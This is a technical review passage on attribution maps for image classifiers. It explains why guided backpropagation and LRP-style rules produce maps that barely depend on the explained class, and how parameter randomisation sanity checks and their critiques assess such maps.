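| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) | w | kept | x − x̄ | yes, unless the network multiplies signals |
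| LRP-0 | a/z | w | kept | x | without biases |
| LRP-γ | a/z_γ | w + γ·w⁺ | kept | x | without biases |
| z+ rule | a/z⁺ | w⁺ | kept | x | without positive biases |
| Deconvnet | 1 | w | set to zero | none | no |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0 | w | set to zero | none | no |

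## Why guided backpropagation redraws the image, 2016–2018

A guided backpropagation map of a cat photograph looks almost the same whether it is computed for the class "tabby" or for a class unrelated to cats. Nie and colleagues showed this on a trained VGG-16 by computing maps for the highest logit and for random logits. The gradient map changed greatly between logits, while the guided and deconvnet maps hardly changed.

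The running example doesn't show this insensitivity, since its guided maps for y and −y were (4, −4) and (1, 1). The insensitivity therefore depends on the size and structure of real convolutional networks as well as on the ReLU rule.

### What the forward pass contributes

*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) treats the gradient map, the deconvnet and a combination of the two as networks that run backward. The combination applies the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. Each backward network receives a signal that selects an output unit, along with the ReLU masks and pooling switches from the forward pass.

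Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the picture is determined by the selected unit or by the masks and switches. They kept the masks and switches from one photograph of a house and changed only the selected unit. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, they selected the most active unit of a layer, then another unit at random, then a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, especially for the deeper layer.

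Masks and switches don't record how strongly a unit responded, but they still contain a lot of information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output plus the masks, the switches or both. The reconstruction error with both was 15 per cent lower than with switches alone and 46 per cent lower than with masks alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare masks and switches to the phases of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phases fix the positions of the waves, and keeping them while replacing the waves' strengths with random numbers leaves the edges of the original image visible.

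They also compared eight versions of the backward pass and found that only those with a backward ReLU recovered the edges. Pooling switches mattered less. Guided backpropagation's ReLU rule without switches produced arguably crisper images than the deconvnet with them.

In the AlexNet test, the gradient map also barely changed with the selected unit, which seems to contradict the VGG-16 result. Both comparisons relied on looking at a few pictures, and they used different networks. They may also have reflected different properties of the maps, because a gradient map can stay bright over the same object while its individual values change completely.

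Nie and colleagues also compared the methods numerically on 10,000 ImageNet test images. For each image, they chose two logits at random and measured the Euclidean distance between the maps each method produced for them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient map than for the other two methods, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. This shows that the gradient map depends on which logit one explains. It doesn't show that the map finds the evidence for a class, because two patterns of random noise are also far apart and the logits of a random network don't represent any class.

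### Random filters that reproduce a patch

Nie and colleagues begin their theoretical argument with an untrained network. It slides N filters across the image, applies a ReLU, and connects all the results to the logits. Each filter covers a patch of p values, where p is 147 for a 7-by-7 colour patch. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance c².

Let q_j be patch j, w_i filter i, and v_ij the weight from filter i at patch j to the logit being explained. Guided backpropagation then sends patch j the signal

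Σ_i max(v_ij, 0) · [w_i·q_j > 0] · w_i,

and the signals add up where patches overlap. The argument has four steps:

1. A filter is active on a patch if the two, taken as vectors, form an angle of less than 90 degrees. Split each filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along the patch affects whether the filter is active, so the other part still points in all directions equally and averages to zero. The part along the patch is a normal variable that counts only when positive, which gives it a mean of c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. Hence E([w_i·q_j > 0]·w_i) = c/√(2π) · q_j/‖q_j‖, where ‖q_j‖ is the patch's length as a vector.
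2. The backward ReLU keeps only positive weights from above, so their average is positive too: E(max(v_ij, 0)) = c/√(2π).
3. These weights are independent of the filters, so the two averages multiply. With many filters, patch j receives approximately N · c²/(2π) · q_j/‖q_j‖, a vector that points in the same direction as the patch.
4. Each patch therefore receives a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the image. The chosen logit has no effect on the average.

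This is Theorem 1, which Nie and colleagues write as "map ≈ x" after rescaling.

The running example has too few filters for this to work. At the input (2, 1), the active filters are (1, −1) and (1, 1). Their sum, (2, 0), is 27 degrees away from the input, and guided backpropagation discards (1, 1). With eight filters of equal length, spaced 45 degrees apart starting at 0, the sum of the active ones would be about 4 degrees away.

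The fourth step also requires all patches to have similar lengths, because the formula divides each patch by its own length. When the lengths differ, the result looks more like an edge drawing than a copy. For example, a one-dimensional image might have the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and patches of two neighbouring pixels. The patches (1, 1) and (3, 3) both become (0.71, 0.71), so the interiors of the dark and bright halves both get the value 1.41. At the border, the patch (1, 3) becomes (0.32, 0.95), so the map dips to 1.02 on the dark side and rises to 1.66 on the bright side.

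Nie and colleagues observed that guided maps from a trained VGG-16 resemble the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, except that the guided maps leave out some of the background.

Theorem 2 covers the other two methods in the same random network. Each lacks one of the two positive averages:

| Method | Average weight from above | Average filter | Average signal to the patch |
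|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | c/√(2π) · q_j/‖q_j‖ | along the patch |
| Gradient map | 0 | c/√(2π) · q_j/‖q_j‖ | 0 |
| Deconvnet | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |

When the average is zero, only random fluctuations remain, so the gradient map is noise, but it is still the correct derivative of the random network's logit. Guided backpropagation produces a recognisable cat even though the network has not been trained.

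### Small filters and max pooling

The number of filters needed grows with their size. The average active filter contributes a length of about 0.4c along the patch, however large p is. The random error around this average is spread over p dimensions, and its length is roughly c√(p/N). Keeping the error below a fraction ε of c therefore takes on the order of p/ε² filters. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error of 0.1 requires about a thousand. If each unit took a whole colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as input, p would be 150,528 and the same formula would give about 15 million units.

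They tested this with random networks. A convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels gave a recognisable guided map of the cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even with the image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and the hidden layer increased to 70,000 units, the fully connected network gave a worse map than a convolutional network with 64 filters. So a clear picture requires small filters as well as a backward ReLU. Nearly all image classifiers of the period had small filters.

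The deconvnet gives noise in this random network because it includes inactive filters, which cancel the active ones on average. Max pooling changes this because an inactive unit outputs zero, so it can be the largest in its neighbourhood only if every other unit there is inactive too. The switches therefore send most of the signal to active units, and the deconvnet gets roughly the same mask as guided backpropagation. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling to the random network, the deconvnet map changed from noise to a recognisable picture, while the other two maps did not change qualitatively.

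This explains why the deconvnet failed when Springenberg and colleagues used it without pooling switches. The match with the ReLU mask is imperfect because pooling also drops active units that have a stronger neighbour. Adding filters doesn't remove this error, and Nie and colleagues suggest it as a reason for the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

### Deep networks

In a deeper network, the first layer receives a signal that has passed through many backward ReLUs. Nie and colleagues argue that this makes little difference if the weights are random. Each rectified signal is non-negative, but the next layer down multiplies it by weights of both signs and adds up many terms, so the sums are again approximately normal with mean zero. The first layer's backward ReLU then rectifies them as before. In a random VGG-16, the guided and deconvnet maps reproduced the photograph's fine details, while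 the gradient map was noise.

The derivation neglects the effect of any single unit on which units above it are active. By the logic of Theorem 1, these small effects need not average out under guided backpropagation. The active filters of a higher layer lean towards the pattern of activity below them, so strongly active units tend to get a more positive signal. This flaw probably helps the conclusion. If each first-layer filter received a signal in proportion to its activity, the average would be

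E(max(w_i·q_j, 0) · w_i) = (c²/2) · q_j,

which is the patch itself, without the division by its length. The copy would then keep differences in brightness that the three-layer formula removes.

### Trained networks

The first step of the argument fails for a trained network, because learned filters no longer point in all directions equally. If every filter in a layer points away from a patch, no unit is active there and the patch disappears from the map. Nie and colleagues call the set of such patches a "dead zone". They therefore expect a trained network to recover only part of the image, and the convolutional layers to determine which part.

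They argue that the class still doesn't matter because a guided map for any single unit in the first fully connected layer would show about the same partial image. The map for a class logit combines these images with weights that the backward ReLU has made non-negative, so the result looks like each of them.

Suppose two units have the guided maps (10, 8) and (10, 7). Combining them with weights 1 and 3 gives (40, 29), and weights 3 and 1 give (40, 31). After rescaling, the two results are hard to tell apart. With weights 1 and −1, which a method without the backward ReLU would allow, the common part cancels and leaves (0, 1), or (0, −1) if the signs are reversed.

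The evidence that units in that layer give similar pictures is weak. Nie and colleagues show histograms of the weights into two randomly chosen units. A histogram shows how often each weight value occurs but not which input it belongs to, so it can't establish that the weights behave like independent draws or that the units give the same picture.

Their experiments with partly trained networks give better support. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. The guided map lost more of the background as more convolutional layers were trained. Once all of those were trained, also loading the trained weights for the fully connected layers, which turn the features into class scores, made almost no difference.

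They also randomised one layer at a time in an otherwise trained network. Randomising the first layer made the map blurry. The map stayed clean when the random layer was at the start of the third or fifth convolutional block, but in the case of the third it also showed much of the background. Later parameter randomisation tests pursued this idea more systematically, and *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) lists the method's independence from higher layers as a disadvantage.

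In another experiment, Nie and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The guided and deconvnet maps barely changed, as one would expect if they mostly redraw the photograph. The gradient map changed a lot, which Nie and colleagues took as confirmation that it is class-sensitive. That inference is less convincing, because Smilkov and colleagues had found that gradients also fluctuate under tiny random changes that leave the classification correct.

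The results for ResNet-50, a network with skip connections, were similar, except that the maps had grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues suspected that the skip connections caused these textures but did not analyse the connections.

### Whether the maps are unrelated to the decision

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is, in principle, unrelated to a network's decisions. Kim and colleagues later described this as proven. But the theorems apply to random networks, whose outputs have no meaning for a map to explain. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an approximate argument and experiments, most of which they judged by eye on a few images.

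For trained networks, guided maps are better described as weakly related to the network's decisions. The convolutional filters that remove the background learned to do so while the network was learning to classify, so the map contains some information about what the network uses. This is consistent with the earlier study in which people could tell the more accurate of two networks from its guided maps. But the filters mostly show what the network retains for all its classes and give little information about why it chose one class over another.

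Random logits are also a lenient test of class sensitivity, because most of them stand for objects that aren't in the photograph and so have no correct map for comparison. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a stricter test using photographs of two kinds of object, and people shown only the guided maps did no better than chance. That result is stronger evidence against using the maps to explain a class than the theorems are.

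The findings also affect the original use of these methods, which was to visualise single units. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a photograph chosen because it strongly activates a unit already represents that unit before the backward pass. For a deep unit, the map may mainly redraw this photograph, and a different unit could give nearly the same map.

### Uses that remain

A guided map can still help locate the main object in a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn object outlines. More than half the object categories were absent from the classifiers' training data. For each image, they made a map for the highest logit and used it as the starting point for GrabCut, a standard segmentation algorithm. The scores below give the overlap between predicted and true object areas as a percentage of their combined area.

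| Starting map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| Guided backpropagation rule | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 48.16 |

A blurred blob, the same for every image, scored 46.27, and an earlier method trained with outlines and boxes scored 57.3. The guided maps therefore contain information about the object, but their sharpness gave no advantage over the gradient map. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map than with one that concentrates on edges. Both networks have max pooling, yet the deconvnet did only slightly better than the blob, so pooling doesn't make the deconvnet equivalent to guided backpropagation in a trained network.

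*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists the detail in guided backpropagation's maps as the method's main strength. That detail can complement a method that identifies the class, as in Guided Grad-CAM, but combining the two doesn't make the detail evidence for the class.

In their electrocardiogram study, Ragonesi and colleagues describe the guided map as measuring each input's relevance to the target score. Some leads may instead rank highly because their traces have shapes that the convolutional layers retain for every possible pathway location. Guided maps of the same recording for the other 23 regions would show how much the ranking depends on the predicted region.

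## Randomising the network: which maps change and why others do not, from 2018

If an attribution map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based the parameter randomisation test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The test replaces trained weights with random ones, computes a new map for the same image and class, and compares it with the original. A map that hardly changes can't help debug the network, because it would look the same if the network had learned something else or nothing at all.

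### Replacing the weights layer by layer

In the cascading version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the last layer first, then the last two, and so on until no trained weights remained. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they divided into 17 blocks, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

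In the running example, the cascade would begin with the output weights 4, −1 and 2. If 1, 3 and −2 take their place, the output at (2, 1) rises from 1 to 10, and the maps change as follows:

| Method | Original map | Map with new output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (3, −5) | (4, 2) |
| LRP-0 or gradient × input | (6, −5) | (8, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, −4) | (4, 2) |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (7, 3) |

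All of these maps change, although the z+ rule still gives x1 most of the relevance. In deep networks, some methods produce maps that hardly change.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with several measures. Spearman rank correlation compares the pixel rankings of two maps, using either signed or absolute attributions. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches, and equals 1 for identical maps.

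Randomising the weights changed the gradient map and the Grad-CAM heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change at any stage, even when all the weights were random. This result was partly wrong. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) obtained different guided maps and confirmed that a bug in the original implementation had kept the maps identical when the cascading randomisation reached the early layers. Their correction agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that randomising the first layer blurs a guided map. The result for the last layers stands, because Sixt and colleagues also found that the guided map stayed the same when they randomised the output layer of VGG-16.

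The bug may also affect a medical example in the original paper. Adebayo and colleagues show guided maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's bone age and for the same network with random weights. The maps are virtually indistinguishable, but the randomised weights include those in the early layers, where the implementation failed.

In the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks were randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods give zero attribution to a pixel that equals the baseline (zero for gradient × input), whatever the weights are. A viewer who looks only at brightness could therefore mistake the map of a random network for a real explanation, although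 its signs are unrelated to the original ones.

A second test randomises the training data instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero changed visibly, but it still had positive values over most of the digit, so it would look plausible to someone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

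Adebayo and colleagues compare guided maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. They trace the resemblance partly to convolution itself. In a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so the derivative is constant there and changes only near an edge. This applies to the plain gradient as well, so visible edges alone don't show that a method has failed.

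### Near-identical maps for different classes

Adebayo and colleagues had reported a clear failure only for guided backpropagation and its variants. Sixt and colleagues tested a wider set of modified rules, including the z+ rule, LRP-αβ, the deconvnet and DeepLIFT. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. All results come from 200 validation images.

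In one test, Sixt and colleagues left the network unchanged and explained a randomly chosen logit instead of the correct one. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for most of the modified rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. When they randomised VGG-16 from the last layer down, the methods split into the same two groups, and most modified rules still gave similar maps after some convolutional layers were randomised. ResNet-50 showed the same split.

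They also show z+ maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", which would look the same to a viewer. After scaling both maps to values between 0 and 1, they reported an L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of 0.000371 for the difference between them.

Randomising the last layer can reverse the sign of a z+ map, because the whole map has the same sign as the logit under this rule. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and an inverted copy of it, and kept the higher similarity. This is reasonable for testing where relevance falls, but a score near 1 does not rule out a change of sign.

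Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers had overlooked the problem because standard image datasets mostly show one kind of object per picture. A map that marks that object looks right for the correct class, and few people ask for the map of a wrong one. They also accept that some applications may not suffer much. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local low-level features may be enough to explain the diagnosis, since the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting evidence.

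### Why the z+ rule loses the class

The z+ rule can be written as one matrix per layer, where each column shows how a unit divides its relevance among the units below. In the running example at (2, 1), unit 1 has the column (1, 0) and unit 2 has the column (2/3, 1/3). Whatever positive relevance the two units receive, x1 gets at least two thirds of the total. New output weights can change x1's share only within this range, so the map (7, 3) still favours x1.

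A deeper network multiplies several such matrices together, and the range becomes narrower with each layer. Suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix, with the columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The columns of the product are the maps that result when all the relevance starts in the first or the second unit at the top:

| Number of layers | Map from the first unit | Map from the second unit | Cosine of the angle between them |
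|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.984 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.9986 |

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Each layer multiplies the difference between the columns by 0.3, and both columns approach (4/7, 3/7). After ten layers, their entries differ by about 0.000006.

A matrix whose columns all point in the same direction has rank one. It can be written as C = cγᵀ, where c is that shared direction and γ contains the length of each column. Multiplying it by any relevance vector v gives

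Cv = c(γᵀv),

which is the fixed pattern c times a single number. The class enters only through v, so it can change only the size or the sign of the map. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which also removes the differences in size.

Sixt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the product of a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. The proof follows the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of the old ones. Each mixture lies between the vectors it combines, so the largest angle cannot grow. They show that under the theorem's conditions this angle shrinks to zero.

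Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they have no non-zero entry in the same place. For example, a layer that passes each unit's relevance to a separate unit mixes nothing, so a chain of such layers would preserve any difference between classes. Convolutions partly resemble this case. With 1-by-1 filters, relevance never moves between positions, so the convergence happens separately at each position. Larger filters gradually mix the positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

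The theorem describes an infinite sequence, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, so Sixt and colleagues simulated how fast the sequence converges. They used random matrices of similar sizes and treated each convolution as having 1-by-1 filters. With non-negative matrices, the columns of the product converged exponentially and agreed to within the computer's rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

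### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence to find where in a trained network the class information disappears. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random numbers, passed these down using the rule under test, and repeated this with other random numbers. The measure is the cosine between the resulting vectors at each layer below. If the chain of matrices has reached rank one, the vectors are parallel whatever the starting numbers. In convolutional layers, they compared the vectors at each position separately.

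With five random vectors for each of the 200 images, the median similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. LRP-αβ with the unusually large values α = 5 and β = 4 (using the convention with a minus sign) was a partial exception, converging less on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

This measurement is stronger evidence than the comparison of maps because it neither changes the network's weights nor uses SSIM. But it tests arbitrary relevance vectors, which may differ more from one another than the vectors for two real classes do.

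Convergence also affected PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that Kindermans and colleagues developed after their work on noise and distractors. The methods estimate which part of a unit's input carries the signal. If h is the input to a unit with weights w, its signal direction, or pattern, is

a = Cov(h)·w / (wᵀ·Cov(h)·w),

where Cov(h) is the matrix of variances and covariances of the inputs. In the earlier example, x1 contained a signal plus a disturbance and x2 contained only the disturbance. If both are independent and have variance 1, the pattern of unit 1 is (1, 0), so x2 correctly gets no credit for a signal it does not contain.

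The pattern of unit 2 is (0.6, 0.4). The weights of the two units, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are at right angles, but the cosine between their patterns is 0.83. Multiplying by the covariance matrix turns every vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Repeating this multiplication, called power iteration, is a standard way to find that direction, and each pattern is the result of one step. Sixt and colleagues note that convergence to the signal direction might even be desirable for PatternNet, which passes signals back through patterns instead of weights. They could not prove that PatternAttribution, which multiplies the patterns by the weights entry by entry, must converge, but in their measurements it did, more slowly than the z+ rule.

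### LRP-0, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation

LRP-0 maps do not converge in this way because the rule's matrices contain negative entries. In the running example, the columns are (2, −1) for unit 1 and (2/3, 1/3) for unit 2. Since LRP-0 also assigns both positive and negative relevance to the hidden units, it can produce maps outside the range between the two columns, such as (6, −5). In a ReLU network, LRP-0 equals gradient × input, and gradients do not converge to a single direction.

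Negative entries alone do not prevent convergence, however. LRP-α2β1 has them but converged in every network Sixt and colleagues tested. With α = 5 and β = 4, the negative entries are larger, but ResNet-50 still showed considerable convergence. On VGG-16, convergence was weaker but the maps were noisier.

DeepLIFT has no such trade-off in these tests. The version that Sixt and colleagues analyse keeps positive and negative relevance apart but lets them influence each other at every linear layer. For a unit whose value is above its baseline, positive relevance comes from positive relevance in the layer above through positive weights, and from negative relevance in that layer through negative weights. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The altered method converged, as expected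 from their theory. A product of two matrices without positive entries is non-negative, so the negative chain converges like the positive one. The experiment supports their explanation well because it changes only the part of the method that, according to their theory, prevents convergence.

Guided backpropagation also exceeded a cosine of 0.99, but Theorem 1 does not explain why, because the weight matrices keep their negative entries and the backward ReLU means the backward pass is not a plain product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues treat this as a different failure and cite Nie and colleagues' analysis of image recovery. Fixing the z+ rule requires some way to pass down negative relevance, whereas removing the backward ReLU from guided backpropagation leaves the ordinary gradient.

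### What composites and contrastive LRP repair

In VGG-16, the upper layers affect an LRP composite's map mainly by coarsely rescaling a fixed pattern, an effect Sixt and Landgraf later described. Sixt and colleagues used their cosine measure to locate where this pattern forms. Relevance vectors stay distinct in the fully connected layers, which use LRP-0, and begin to converge where the rule changes to LRP-αβ.

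This repair is less effective in ResNet-50. Only one fully connected layer follows the convolutions, and a layer before it averages each feature map over all positions. In the backward pass, every position of the last convolutional layer therefore receives the same gradient. The last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3-by-3 filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image. Sixt and colleagues conclude that composites don't prevent global convergence in this network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues obtained good results with composites on CaffeNet and VGG-16, but these may not carry over to ResNet-50.

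Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares classes explicitly. It computes one map for the chosen logit and another for all the other logits together, and divides each by its sum. It then subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative results to zero. For the three-layer chain in the table, the maps of the two top units are (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444). The contrastive map is (0.027, 0) for the first unit and (0, 0.027) for the second. The subtraction removes what the maps share, so a viewer can tell the classes apart.

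But the subtraction happens after the convergence, so it can only use the difference that remains. With ten layers, that difference would be about 0.000006, although rescaling could make the resulting map look as bright as any other. In larger networks, the differences between classes would also tend towards the single pattern that shrinks most slowly from layer to layer. Sixt and colleagues judge that contrastive LRP improves the response to the class without solving the underlying problem. They say the same of a variant that subtracts only at the last fully connected layer, because further non-negative layers below would make its maps converge again.

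*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the classes compete for each pixel. On a VGG network, ordinary LRP still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks had been randomised. The competition removed much of this structure, which makes the map more specific to the network's weights. The randomisation test cannot show whether the remaining pixels are the ones the class depends on.

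### Whether the task can hide a difference

Later papers used the cascading test to support new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), for instance, reports that the rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation falls as more of a ResNet-18 is randomised. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists failing such sanity checks among the common failure modes of attribution methods. Other researchers have questioned what passing or failing means.

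Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the usual datasets can make a sound method fail the randomisation test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map of the trained network should mark it. A random network also responds mostly to the digit, so its map may mark it too, and the two maps would be similar even though the method depends on the network. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the test uses.

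Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look at something different from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, the guided maps of this network clearly differed from those of a random one.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images. One network learned to identify the digit and another learned to identify the added shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy. Both the guided and the gradient maps marked the object that mattered for each task.
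- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and used the label of the photograph from one fixed group of classes. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs was about 77 per cent accurate. Its maps were positive only on the relevant photograph in the examples shown, while a random network's maps were positive on both.

They conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. Their experiments refute the idea that guided maps are independent of the trained network, although they judged the maps by eye. The result fits Nie and colleagues' account, in which trained convolutional filters remove part of the image from the guided map. A network whose task does not depend on the baboon can learn filters that respond to it less.

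Yona and Greenfeld compare separately trained or entirely random networks, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the last layers. In the shape task, one network learned about digits and another about shapes, so the difference between their maps may come from the convolutional layers. A harder test would be to train a single network with one output for the digit and another for the shape, and compare the two outputs' maps. Guided maps had already failed a similar test in Selvaraju and colleagues' study of photographs containing two kinds of object.

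*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms part of the original pattern on images. All the methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to randomised weights, as did DeepLIFT. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) cite the same study as evidence that a method's result can vary greatly with the model and the task.

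### Noise and features that survive randomisation

Binder and colleagues object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Several of them helped to develop LRP, which often ranks badly on it. Their objection was prompted by conflicting results from an occlusion test, which covers the image regions that a map marks as important. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than gradient maps on the occlusion test, but worse on the randomisation test.

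Part of their explanation concerns SSIM. For two patches A and B, one factor of the index is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a strong response to randomisation. A method that ignored the network and returned new random noise each time would get an almost perfect score. The original paper contains evidence of this. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise to calibrate their measures, the similarity was about zero on every measure.

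Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise. This makes comparisons between methods less reliable, but a method still fails the test if its maps stay the same when the network is randomised.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. They write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper layers. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a correct map must give that pixel little relevance both before and after randomisation. In their example, with VGG-16 randomised above its twelfth layer, the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and a flagstick remained visible.

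Strongly active units also tend to remain important after randomisation. For a single unit with random weights, Binder and colleagues calculate the probability that a group of weak inputs contributes more than a group of strong ones whose total is positive. If both groups have the same number of inputs and the strong inputs are at least ten times as strong, the probability is at most about 3 per cent. It rises to 25 per cent if there are 100 times as many weak inputs as strong ones, so a large, faintly active background can still outweigh a small object.

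Skip connections can preserve even more of the signal, because much of it can bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still strongly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct, since the network's output had not changed much. This is a good objection to randomising single layers in such networks, but it applies less to the cascading test, which randomises the output layer first and so breaks the link between the features and the class.

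These arguments explain why faithful maps may stay somewhat similar, but they don't explain the nearly identical maps of a Persian cat and a spaniel. In that comparison, all the weights were trained and only the logit changed. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether a map responds to randomisation, not to choose between two methods that both respond.

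### Revised versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the test and collects earlier recommendations. These include keeping the signs of the attributions, and randomising from the first layer upward so that trained lower layers cannot pass on their features. The paper also recommends scaling maps by the square root of the average squared attribution instead of using the smallest and largest values, which vary almost arbitrarily between methods.

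Their first revision, Smooth MPRT, reduces the noise before comparing maps. It adds small random changes to the image 50 times and averages the resulting maps, for both the original and the randomised network. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this made gradient-based methods appear considerably less sensitive to randomisation, while guided backpropagation and the z+ rule scored almost as before. Noise had therefore made the gradient methods appear more sensitive than they were, as Binder and colleagues had argued.

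However, the differences between methods shrank only slightly. The largest gap in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Hedström and colleagues present this as a reduced discrepancy, but about nine tenths of the gap remained. Averaging over more than 50 copies changed the scores little, so the noise this procedure can remove explains only a small part of the original result.

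Their second revision, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution values of each map into a histogram and calculates the entropy, −Σ p·log(p), where p is the share of values in each bin. A map with a few distinct values has low entropy, and one with widely spread values has high entropy. If e is the original map's entropy and ê is the entropy after all weights have become random, the score is

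(ê − e) / e.

A positive score means the map has become more complex. Hedström and colleagues expect this of a faithful method because the random network's output is less certain. They tested ten attribution methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two small networks. No method was best in every case, and no method's maps became as complex as a purely random attribution.

Efficient MPRT avoids the problem with SSIM but loses information about location. The four-pixel maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) have the same histogram, so the score would be zero even if all the relevance moved from the first pixel to the last. The test also compares only a fully trained network with a fully random one. A guided map can therefore change because the convolutional filters have changed, even if it does not depend on the last layers. Detecting the failure that Sixt and colleagues found still requires changing the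 last layers or the explained class separately.

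## Deletion tests and tasks with known answers, 2015–2026

A map can pass the randomisation test and still mark the wrong inputs. To check whether it marks the right ones, researchers either delete the inputs it ranks highest and measure how the output changes, or use a task where they already know which inputs matter. Guided backpropagation does well on some of these tests and very badly on others.

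### Pixel flipping

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended a test that Bach and colleagues had used on black-and-white images. The test, usually called pixel flipping, ranks the regions of an image by their values in the map. It replaces the highest-ranked region with noise, then the next, and records the class score f after each step. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the result after L steps is

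AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)),

averaged over many images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a high value means that the score fell early.

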